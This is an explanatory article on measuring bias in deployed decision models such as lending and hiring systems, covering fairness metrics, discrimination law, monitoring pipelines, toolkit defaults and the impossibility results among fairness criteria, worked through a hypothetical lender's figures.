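# Measuring and reporting bias in deployed AI models: metrics, thresholds and disputes over fairness definitions

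## What a bias figure measures

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of an automated system to produce systematically different results for different groups of people. Lenders, employers, police forces and benefits agencies use statistical models to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, an interview, a visit or a payment. A bias figure measures how unequally such a model treats different groups. It might be the difference between the approval rates of men and women, or between the rates at which the model wrongly rejects older and younger applicants.

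The research field behind these measures is called algorithmic fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) places the field's origins in the overlap between machine learning, law and political philosophy. The field started from the observation that a model can be very accurate on average and still fail one part of the population. For example, a credit model might maximise its owner's profit while rejecting minority applicants who would have repaid, because its training data come from decades when banks refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods.

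### A lender and its 2,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender uses a model to assess 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. If given loans, 600 people in A and 400 in B would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is in fact true, so the base rates here are 60% and 40%. The model does not know who would repay, so it gives each applicant a score that estimates how likely they are to do so. The lender approves everyone who scores above a chosen level, called the score cut-off. In both groups, it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

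| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (good approvals) | 480 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 80 |
| Would not repay, approved (bad approvals) | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused | 320 | 480 |
| All approvals | 560 | 440 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a given decision. It is 56% for A (80% of 600 plus 20% of 400, or 560 out of 1,000) and 44% for B (80% of 400 plus 20% of 600, or 440 out of 1,000). The 12-point gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Most of the common bias figures are ratios of cells in a table like this one, and they differ in which cells the analyst uses as the numerator and denominator.

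A real lender has to fill in the table from its records, which are incomplete. It judges whether a prediction was right by comparing it with the outcome label, which is the recorded result. For a loan, that might be "missed no payments in two years". The lender refused 1,000 of these 2,000 people and has no outcome label for any of them because they had no loan to repay. It can compute the selection rates exactly from its files but can only estimate how many of the refusals were mistakes.

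### A gap, a worse model, an unjust decision

Whether this model is biased depends on what "bias" means. If it means a gap in results between groups, the model has a bias of 12 points. If it means lower accuracy for one group, the answer depends on how accuracy is measured. The model decides correctly for 800 of 1,000 people in each group (in A, 480 good approvals and 320 correct refusals). But of the people it approves, 14% in A and 27% in B fail to repay, so an approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in B. This difference follows from the groups' unequal base rates.

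Selection rates can also be equal when decisions are less accurate for one group than for the other. A lender could assess A's applicants carefully and approve the best 500, then approve 500 of B's by lottery. The selection rates would match, but only half of the lottery decisions would be right, with 200 good approvals and 300 correct refusals.

People also call a decision biased when they mean that it was unjust. The table can't settle whether it was, because that depends on why the model gave low scores to the people it refused, whether those reasons are relevant to repaying a loan, whether the lender had another workable method, and perhaps on how B's members came to have the lower base rate. Even a large gap can have an acceptable explanation. A model can also treat people unjustly without producing any gap. Ferrara describes one that favours a group on one input and penalises it on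 another, so the effects cancel in the approval rates while individuals still face different rules according to their group.

Some newer methods test why a model made its decisions. One that Ferrara presents takes the contribution of each input to each decision and trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model beats chance, Ferrara concludes that the first treats the groups differently. That is a stronger finding than a gap in approvals, but the second model would probably also beat chance wherever a relevant input, such as income, differs between the groups. Another of Ferrara's methods removes the influence of the relevant inputs, then measures any remaining dependence on group. This comes closer to what people mean by injustice, but someone still has to decide which inputs are relevant, and that can't be determined statistically. A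 metric can therefore measure a gap in results or accuracy, but it provides only evidence, sometimes weak, about injustice.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Discrimination law has a similar problem. It starts from protected characteristics, the traits on which the law forbids discrimination. Britain has a single list of nine, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Your rights under the Equality Act 2010* sets out: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The United States protects different traits through different statutes, including separate acts for age and for disability at work.

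US lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm based on a protected trait, and disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral policy, whatever the intent. The EEOC, the US regulator for discrimination at work, also called disparate impact "adverse impact" in its guidance on hiring algorithms. The closest British terms are direct and indirect discrimination, and the Equality Act bans both, as the House of Commons Library's *A short introduction to equality law* (2022) sets out.

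Disparate impact entered US law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* A power company had set job criteria that screened out a disproportionate number of Black applicants and had no significant relation to how well people did the job. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, even though the criteria were neutral on their face. Courts now decide such claims in stages. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall. The applicants first show that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer may then answer that workers need to reach the shelves. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory arrangement, such as step stools, would meet the same need.

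In the lender's case, group B's applicants would first have to show that the cut-off, or some input of the model, causes the difference between 56% and 44%. (B's rate is 79% of A's, just under the 80% line that the EEOC's regulations generally apply in employment cases.) The lender would reply that the score predicts repayment. The applicants would then have to produce another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. A bias figure is used at the start of this argument to show the gap, and at the end to compare the models. It doesn't show whether the lender's justification is good, and the Congressional Research Service states explicitly that a statistical disparity alone creates no liability.

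Computer scientists borrowed the terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" from law but changed their meanings. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, found that machine-learning papers often take disparate treatment to mean using the protected trait as an input, and disparate impact to mean any difference in outcomes. In court, the key question about disparate treatment is whether discriminatory intent motivated the decision, and Xiang and Raji doubt that the concept applies to the non-human parts of a system at all. The machine-learning definition makes disparate treatment look easy to remedy by deleting the column for race. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), this makes disparate treatment unlikely, but disparate impact may remain. It often does, because other inputs, such as postcode, can reveal much of the same information.

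The table does not show intent either. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) considers a developer who picks inputs because they correlate with group membership, in order to treat the groups differently. That is disparate treatment, but it has the same statistical effects as disparate impact. Two lenders could therefore produce identical tables, one through malice and the other through carelessness. An outside auditor who can only submit test cases and see the results could not tell the lenders apart. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list developers' intentions among the things such audits miss.

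If a lender responds to its gap by lowering the cut-off for group B alone, it is using the protected trait to make decisions, which can itself be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a city discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the racial distribution of the scores. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment and that the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

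The legal weight of a gap is disputed in the United States, though the dispute does not affect how the gap is calculated. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, issued a rule on April 22, 2026 that removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation. According to the CFPB's summary of that regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, US credit law does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Two non-profit organisations sued to stop the change in October, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Justice Department took a similar position on employment in June, when its lawyers issued an opinion calling disparate-impact liability under Title VII unconstitutional. The opinion does not change the statute, and Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*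 that it does not end private claims.

### How many people a gap reaches

If group B had A's selection rate, the lender would approve 120 more of its 1,000 group B applicants. A national scoring service that used the same model to assess 5 million people from group B would publish the same selection rates, 56 and 44 percent, but the difference would amount to 600,000 approvals. Bias exposure is the number of people a measured disparity affects and how seriously it harms them, which the percentages don't show. Severity matters as much as the number of people because being denied a store card is an annoyance, while being denied a mortgage or a disability payment can change the course of someone's life.

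Scale can also make things worse for each person. Suppose someone who would repay a loan applies to ten lenders. If each lender has its own model, each model wrongly refuses 20% of such people, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in ten million. If all ten lenders use the same model and cut-off, the chance is one in five. Real markets are somewhere in between, because separate models use much the same credit files.

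Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in the records of 3 million job applicants whose 4 million applications all went through one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. The study also includes something close to a true exposure figure. Of the applications that Black applicants submitted, 25.87% went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US employment discrimination standards. The corresponding share for Asian applicants was 14.74%. Because these percentages count applications, positions with more applicants weigh more. Many of those applications may have succeeded, and some of the screening may have been justified, so the figures do not mean that a quarter of Black applicants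 were unfairly rejected.

Large raw totals require even more caution. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job-seekers allege that the recommendation system of Workday, a vendor of hiring software, discriminated by race, age and disability. Four of the plaintiffs, all over forty, say that they applied for hundreds of jobs through the system and were rejected almost every time without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. Workday stated in its filings that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" through its tools in the period at issue, as quoted in Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). This figure counts rejections for every reason, including legitimate ones, so it is an upper limit on how many rejections any bias in the tools could have caused, but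 not evidence that the tools were biased.

Wide exposure is not a sufficient objection to a shared tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) identifies systematic exclusion as the most prominent complaint against many deciders relying on one algorithm, but also notes that such tools replace idiosyncratic human judgement. If the loan officers whom a model replaced produced a 20-point gap between groups, the model's 12-point gap is an improvement, however many people it affects. Few organisations kept records that would show the old gap.

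### Who wants the number, and for what

An applicant whom the lender has refused wants to know whether the decision would have been different if they had belonged to the other group. Group figures are poor evidence on that and can suggest the wrong answer. In the lender's table, 120 of the 440 refusals in group A (27%) are mistakes, compared with 80 of the 560 in group B (14%). A refused applicant from group A is almost twice as likely to have been refused by mistake, even though group B has the lower approval rate.

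Many deployers, the organisations that use a model on people, bought it from a vendor and need to know whether the vendor's bias figure will hold for their own applicants. A figure that pools many customers may not. Workday, itself a vendor, argued in court that the impact of its tools could vary from one employer to another, for instance where a tool trains itself on each employer's workforce. The judge did not accept this as grounds for refusing to let the plaintiffs proceed together, but it is still a warning to buyers. A deployer that wants a reliable answer needs figures from its own records.

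A board of directors wants to know whether managers would have noticed a problem and how much trouble the organisation could be in, which matters more to it than the size of the gap. Boards sometimes hire an outside auditor to find out. Cen and Alur distinguish such auditors from third parties whom the organisation neither chose nor pays. Regulators belong to the second group and ask whether the system complies with a rule. To answer that, they need a figure that every firm computes in the same way and some agreement on who must prove what. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes that the system complies, as a court presumes innocence, until the data are strong enough to reject that presumption.

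The public, and the journalists and non-profit groups that investigate on its behalf, may want to know whether an organisation should use such a model at all and who is harmed by its mistakes. Selection rates alone do little to answer these questions. Readers would need the whole table, the number of people it covers, and some account of how the organisation made these decisions before it had a model.

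## Computing bias metrics from a live model's records

To fill in its table, a lender with a live model usually relies on software that repeats the job on a schedule.

### From a decision to a dashboard

The pipeline starts when the model scores an applicant and the system saves a record with an ID, the date, the inputs, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the decision. If staff can overrule the model, the record needs both the model's recommendation and the final decision, because the gap between groups may differ between the two. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) makes this point about hiring, where a model's output shows who ranked highly but not who got an offer.

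Next, the software adds each person's group to their record. This information is often stored in a separate file. When it is missing, the lender has to estimate it or leave those people out of the figures.

The outcome is recorded last, sometimes years after the decision, and the software uses the ID to match the two. *Ingest Ground Truth labels and merge them with predictions*, part of the documentation for an AWS monitoring product, tells customers to file outcomes under the date they collected them, which may differ from the prediction date. Grouping loans by that filing date can produce badly misleading results. If the outcome label is "missed no payments in two years", a borrower who misses a payment in month three gets a label that month, while a reliable borrower gets one only after two years, so the first outcomes to arrive are all failures. The lender should group loans by the month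 of the decision and wait until every loan in the group is two years old.

The software then adds up the records over a time window. Shorter windows reveal changes sooner but contain fewer people. AWS's *Schedule Bias Drift Monitoring Jobs* describes an hourly monitor with an adjustable offset for late outcomes. If the lender's 2,000 applicants arrived evenly over a 30-day month, each hourly window would contain about three. If the lender approved nobody from group A in that hour, calculating the impact ratio would require dividing by zero. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*, the monitor publishes infinite values as an enormous number and does not publish errors, so a missing point on the chart can mean the calculation failed.

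After that, the software computes the metrics, stores them and sends them to a dashboard. It should store the counts for each group as well as the rates, because an analyst can add up counts from several months but can't calculate the overall impact ratio from monthly ratios alone. AWS closed the two products that did this work, Clarify and Model Monitor, to new customers on July 30, 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends, as a replacement, open-source code that calculates selection rates, error rates and precision for each group, and sends an alert when a gap crosses a level the customer has chosen. AWS's *Clarify availability change* calls the metrics "standardized arithmetic" that customers can reproduce in their own code. That is accurate, and most of the difficulty is in getting the right records for the calculations.

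### Selection, errors and predictive value

The common metrics for decisions have these formulas and, for the lender, these values.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B | Whose outcomes it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approvals ÷ applicants | 56% | 44% | Nobody's |
| True positive rate | good approvals ÷ all who would repay | 80% | 80% | Everyone's |
| False positive rate | bad approvals ÷ all who would not repay | 20% | 20% | Everyone's |
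| Positive predictive value | good approvals ÷ approvals | 85.7% | 72.7% | Approved applicants' |
| Wrongful rejection rate | refused who would repay ÷ all refused | 27.3% | 14.3% | Refused applicants' |

An analyst measures the disparity in each row by subtracting or dividing. The selection rates differ by 12 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 44 ÷ 56, or 0.786. Neither error rate differs between the groups. The predictive values differ by 13 points, and so do the wrongful rejection rates, which statisticians call false omission rates.

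The gap in predictive value doesn't show that the lender held B to a looser standard, even though more of B's approved borrowers fail to repay. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues explain why in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025). Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk perfectly and lends to everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most of one group's borrowers have risks near 2% and most of another's have risks near 9%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied one standard to everyone. The standard is only the 10% cutoff, but a group's default rate averages over all its borrowers below that cutoff.

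Metric names also cause confusion. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* defines the "difference in acceptance rates" as the gap in positive predictive value, which is 13 points here. Most readers would take the phrase to mean the gap in approval rates, which is 12 points, and the numbers are so close that they might not notice the mistake. The "difference in rejection rates" on the same page likewise compares the shares of rejections that were correct. It therefore helps to ask a vendor for the formula behind a bias figure as well as the metric's name.

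### Metrics for scores

The metrics above treat an applicant who just clears the cut-off like one who clears it easily. Other metrics use the scores themselves.

A calibration curve shows whether the same score corresponds to the same repayment rate in each group. The analyst sorts people into bands by score, then compares the average predicted chance of repayment in each band with the share who did repay, separately for A and B. If 200 borrowers from B have scores of about 75% and 140 of them repay, the model overestimates repayment in that band by about 5 points. Averaging the sizes of these errors across the bands, weighted by the number of people in each, gives a single number called the expected calibration error. It doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

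Coots and colleagues drew such curves using 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform funded in 2019. The platform withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same inputs, without race or gender. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers. It underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. They then checked this against the platform's real prices and found that, at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. An outside regulator could run this second check without seeing the model, since it requires only interest rates, repayments and an estimate of each borrower's group. (The platform had estimated race and gender from names, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.)

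The standardised mean difference is simpler and can be calculated without outcome data. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within a group. If the lender's scores average 612 in A and 588 in B, with a standard deviation of 80 in both, the standardised difference is 24 ÷ 80, or 0.30. Because the result has no units, an analyst can compare models that score on different scales.

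New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software, and many of these tools produce a score without making a decision. For such tools, the audit uses a scoring rate, which the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) defines as the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is a category's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any category. In a worked example in New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. When the example divides people by both sex and ethnicity, two categories tie for the highest rate, which is used to calculate every other category's ratio, and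 one of the two has only four people.

The lender approves exactly half of its 2,000 applicants, so its cut-off is the median score. Its scoring rates are therefore the same as its selection rates, 56% and 44%, and the ratio is again 0.786. At any other cut-off, the ratio of scoring rates could differ from the ratio of selection rates.

### Differences, ratios and what they count

Suppose the lender's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with the averages and spread given above. A cut-off of 600 produces the earlier rates of 56% and 44%. The table shows the results at two other cut-offs for the same model and applicants. Each ratio is B's rate divided by A's.

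| Cut-off | A approved | B approved | Difference | Ratio of approvals | Ratio of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91.9% | 86.4% | 5.5 points | 0.94 | 1.68 |
| 600 | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 0.79 | 1.27 |
| 700 | 13.6% | 8.1% | 5.5 points | 0.60 | 1.06 |

The cut-off that is most unequal depends on the metric. It is 600 by the difference in approval rates, 700 by the ratio of approval rates and 500 by the ratio of rejection rates. If a lender raised its cut-off from 600 to 700, it could truthfully say it had halved the gap, even though B's chance of a loan had fallen from 79% of A's to 60%, as a critic could point out. The standardised mean difference and the scoring-rate ratio would not change, since neither depends on the cut-off.

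Ratios exaggerate gaps between small percentages and shrink gaps between large ones. At a cut-off of 500, nearly everyone gets a loan, so the approval ratio is close to 1, but people in B are 68% more likely to be refused. The difference between two rates is the same size whether one counts approvals or rejections, but it can make a serious disparity look trivial when the event is rare. If a benefits agency investigates 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only one percentage point, but the first group is twice as likely to be investigated. Publishing both groups' rates is safest because readers can then calculate the ratio and the difference themselves.

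Whoever computes the metrics also has to know whether a positive prediction is good or bad for the person it describes. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested lending models that predict default, so the positive prediction was the one applicants didn't want. For those models, a ratio above 1 is the adverse result, and a check only for values below 0.8 would miss it.

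### The outcomes a lender never learns

Selection rates are the most widely used metrics in practice, largely because they can be calculated without outcome data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who audit hiring systems, think this is why New York requires the impact ratio and no other fairness metric, although they consider it "both limited and misleading" as a test of fairness. Coots and colleagues report that impact ratios are also the most common way to assess algorithmic lending. A lender can calculate selection rates on the day it makes its decisions, but it must wait at least two years to calculate a true positive rate for two-year loans, and it may have replaced the model by then.

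A lender never observes loan outcomes for the applicants it refuses. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. It can affect most of a lender's data. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a study of how to verify claims about risk when such outcomes are missing, uses 2012 applications to LendingClub, a US lending platform. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of the 390,644 applications, or 86%.

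Error rates calculated only from records with outcomes can't reveal bias between the groups. Everyone left in the data got a loan, so the lender approved 100% of the people in the data who repaid and 100% of those who defaulted. The true and false positive rates are therefore 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap in true positive rates among accepted people is always zero, whatever the real gap is. A dashboard that drops unmatched records will show perfect equalised odds for any lender, including one that refuses nearly every creditworthy applicant from group B.

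If the lender assumes nothing about the people it refused, it can only place the true positive rate within a wide range. In group B, it approved 320 people who repaid and refused 560. The true positive rate is 36% (320 ÷ 880) if all 560 would have repaid, and 100% if none would have. For group A, the range is 52% to 100%.

The lender can narrow the range by predicting the missing outcomes with a second model. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion from errors in these predictions grows with a group's rejection rate multiplied by the average error among its rejected applicants. The same average error therefore has a larger effect on the group that the lender rejects more often. Suppose the second model is right on average about A's refused applicants but overestimates the repayment rate of B's by 10 points. It would count 56 too many good borrowers among B's 560 refused applicants.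 B's true positive rate would appear to be 320 ÷ 456, or 70%, and the lender would report a 10-point gap where none exists. An error in the other direction could just as easily hide a real gap.

Such errors are likely because the second model learns from approved applicants, who differ from the rest. LendingClub's files even record the two groups differently. *Hidden Tails* notes that the amount listed for an issued loan may reflect a reduction by the credit department, while the amount for a rejected application is the full amount requested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research finding that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for the whole applicant pool.

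Another technique gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. It works only if the lender approved some such applicants, and under a strict cut-off nobody with a low score has a loan. The lender could address this by approving a few low scorers at random. If it approved 5% of the applicants it now refuses, it would lend to 28 more people in B, of whom about 4 would repay, and to 22 more in A, of whom about 6 would. That is a lot of bad loans for a rough estimate, though a lender could collect the evidence over several years. The algorithm that Valdrighi and colleagues propose encourages this kind of exploration. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness of a system that knew every true outcome, but those tests don't show how well it would work with real borrowers.

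Outside lending, some organisations use a substitute for the true outcome. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run AI models in production, describes a system for monitoring medical-imaging AI that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and treats them as the correct answers. The review warns that these substitute labels may be wrong too. If they are wrong more often for one group, they would create or conceal a gap in the bias figures, in the same way as the lender's second model.

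### From a rate to a number of people

Multiplying the selection gap (A's rate minus B's) by the number of applicants in B gives an exposure count, which here is the 120 extra approvals B would need to match A's rate. The four-fifths threshold is 80% of A's rate, or 44.8%. B would need 448 approvals to reach it and has 440, so 8 more would be enough.

A lender that reports 8 and a campaigner who reports 120 are describing the same gap. The smaller number shows how close the lender is to the 0.8 threshold, but it is a poor measure of how many people the disparity affects. It is also based on the assumption that the lender would reach the threshold by approving more people. The lender could instead refuse 10 more applicants from A, which would lower A's approvals to 550 and raise the ratio to exactly 0.8 without any additional loans for B.

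Only 80 of B's refused applicants would have repaid, so at least 40 of the 120 extra loans would have to go to people who would not repay them. The figure of 120 therefore overstates how many people in B the lender refused by mistake. An exposure count based on mistaken refusals would be 80 for B and 120 for A. That count is closer to what most people mean by harm, but it depends on outcomes the lender doesn't have. A report that gives an exposure count should state which kind it is.

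### Toolkit defaults and composite scores

Many analysts use free software for these calculations and accept its default settings. The best known packages are Fairlearn, from Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), from IBM. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines the demographic parity difference as the highest group selection rate minus the lowest, and the ratio as the lowest divided by the highest. The ratio therefore never exceeds 1 and does not show which group is disadvantaged. For the running example, Fairlearn would return 0.786 both for approvals (44% in B over 56% in A) and for rejections (44% in A over 56% in B).

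For equalised odds, Fairlearn calculates the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates, then returns the larger. For the R programming language, tidymodels' *Equalized odds* describes an equivalent default. Returning the larger gap prevents a good result on one rate from hiding a bad one on the other, but it is sensitive to tiny groups. In an example from Fairlearn's documentation, with 18 people in three groups, the function returns 1.0, the worst possible value. That value comes from false positive rates based on one person in one group and two in another.

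AIF360 has a function that subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's and averages the two gaps, keeping their signs. Fairlearn's developers point out in a GitHub discussion that the gaps can then cancel out. Suppose the lender's model got worse for group B alone, and approved 70% of those who would repay instead of 80%, and 30% of those who would not instead of 20%. The gaps would be minus 10 and plus 10 points, so AIF360's average would be zero, while Fairlearn would report 0.10. The impact ratio would improve, because B's selection rate would rise to 46% and the ratio to 0.82, above the four-fifths line. The lender would be making 100 more wrong decisions about people in B, but AIF360's average and the impact ratio would both look fine.

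Calibration is harder to measure with these packages. *seeBias* (2025), which presents a rival tool, reports that neither AIF360 nor Fairlearn directly implements calibration-based fairness checks. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, also lists calibration by subgroup as missing from Fairlearn. Both packages also produce static reports, as Narla points out, so a deployer that wants to monitor a live model has to build the rest of the pipeline around them.

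Monitoring products sometimes combine several gaps into one number. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) averages the absolute values of the gaps, so they can't cancel out as they do in the example above. The average still can't show whether creditworthy people are being denied loans or people who can't afford loans are getting them, and these problems call for different remedies.

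A general "bias risk score" would hide more. Suppose a product averaged the lender's gaps in selection (12 points), true positive rate (0), false positive rate (0) and predictive value (13). The score would be about 6, the same as for a lender with a gap of 6 points on every metric. The weights are a judgement about which kinds of unfairness matter, and a buyer who sees only the total can't examine them. If outcomes were missing for rejected applicants and the product calculated error rates from approved applicants alone, both error rate gaps would be zero for every lender, and the score would be half the average of the other two gaps.

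## Why the main fairness criteria cannot all hold at once

The lender's error rates are the same in both groups, but its selection rates differ by 12 points and its positive predictive values by 13. Closing either gap would open another. A metric becomes a fairness criterion when someone requires it to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. When base rates differ, equalised odds conflicts with each of the other two, except in a few special cases. The proofs use only school arithmetic, and readers can check them using just the lender's table.

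### Equal error rates or equal predictive value

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) proved that equalised odds conflicts with predictive parity, and used the result to explain racial gaps in the errors of COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. The proof amounts to counting a group's bad approvals in two ways.

Take group B. The lender approves 80% of the 400 people who would repay, which makes 320 good approvals. The positive predictive value is 72.7%, so there are 27.3 bad approvals for every 72.7 good ones, or 0.375 for each good one. That makes 320 × 0.375 = 120 bad approvals. Those 120 people are also 20% of the 600 who would not repay, and that 20% is the false positive rate. With p for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, the same steps give, for any group:

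false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

If A and B have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for A and 0.667 for B, so their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose the lender wants B's predictive value to match A's 85.7%, while still approving 80% of B's good borrowers. A predictive value of 85.7% means approving one bad borrower for every six good ones, so the lender can approve only 53 bad borrowers alongside the 320 good ones. B's false positive rate then has to fall from 20% to 8.9%, while A's stays at 20%. B's approvals drop from 440 to 373, and the impact ratio drops from 0.786 to 0.667, which is the ratio of the base rates (40 ÷ 60). Whenever two groups have the same predictive value and true positive rate, their selection rates are proportional to their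 base rates.

The lender could instead lower A's predictive value to B's 72.7%. It would then have to approve 180 of A's 400 bad borrowers, a false positive rate of 45%, and the impact ratio would again be 0.667. It can't hold B's false positive rate at 20% and also raise B's predictive value to 85.7%, because the formula then requires a true positive rate of 180%. Even if it approved all 400 of B's good borrowers, approving 120 bad ones would limit the predictive value to 76.9%.

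The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model makes no bad approvals. The second exception doesn't require perfect prediction, though people often describe it that way. A very cautious lender might approve half the good borrowers in each group and none of the bad ones. In both groups, its predictive value would be 100%, its false positive rate 0% and its true positive rate 50%, although it would have refused 500 people who would repay. Its refusals would still be less reliable in A, where 43% would be mistakes, than in B, where 25% would be.

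### The same conflict in scores

A lender that relies on scores might want them to be calibrated within groups, so that 70% of people with a score of 70% repay in both groups. It might also want the average score among people who would repay to be the same in both groups, and the average among people who would not repay to be the same too. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no score can meet all three requirements unless the groups have the same base rate of repayment or the score predicts perfectly.

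Calibration fixes the total of a group's scores. If ten people each score 70%, seven of them repay, and their scores also add up to seven. Adding up every score in the group in this way gives the number of its members who would repay, which is 600 in A and 400 in B. Now let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not. In A, 600y + 400x = 600, and in B, 400y + 600x = 400. Rearranging either equation gives:

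x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is 1.5 for group A and 0.667 for group B, so the only values that fit both groups are x = 0 and y = 1. At those values, everyone who would repay scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

The lender could turn its decisions into calibrated scores by giving each person the repayment rate of people in the same group who received the same decision. Approved applicants would score 85.7% in A and 72.7% in B, and refused applicants 27.3% and 14.3%. Although each score would be accurate for the people who received it, applicants who would repay would average 74% in A but 61% in B.

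### Equal error rates or equal selection rates

A group's approvals consist of good ones and bad ones, so:

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

If both groups have the same error rates, A's selection rate minus B's equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the lender, the gap is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points. It is zero only if the base rates match or the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, in which case its decisions carry no information about repayment.

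Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe a model that satisfies demographic parity and has equal error rates across groups, but does no better than a lottery. A bank preselects mortgage applications from experienced workers, 33% of whom repay on time, and from young workers, 10% of whom do. In both groups, it preselects 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who don't. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry, recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity.

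Better prediction doesn't remove this conflict. A perfect model would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.667, which is worse than the lender's current 0.786.

Demographic parity and predictive parity, by contrast, can hold together if the lender accepts less accurate decisions for one group. By making some of its decisions about A at random, it could approve 440 people from A, 320 of whom would repay, as in B. The selection rates and predictive values would then match, but half of the people refused in A would have repaid, compared with 14% in B.

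### What the proofs assume

The proofs apply to outcomes with two values, such as repaying or not, and to groups whose base rates differ. They apply to any method of making decisions, so a lender that replaced its model with loan officers would face the same conflicts, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. Their proof holds even if the lender knows the exact chance of repayment for every combination of inputs, so better estimates don't help unless they come close to predicting with certainty who will repay.

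The proofs also do not depend on why the base rates differ. Analysts calculate base rates from outcome labels. If those labels are less accurate for one group, part of the difference may be measurement error, and correcting the labels could reduce the conflict between the criteria.

The proofs also assume that equality must be exact, that both criteria apply to the same output (a score or a decision), and that people's behaviour is fixed. Relaxing any of these assumptions might avoid the conflict.

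### Accepting small gaps

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. A score can come close to meeting all three requirements only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that in practice there is more room to come close to all three than the word "impossibility" suggests.

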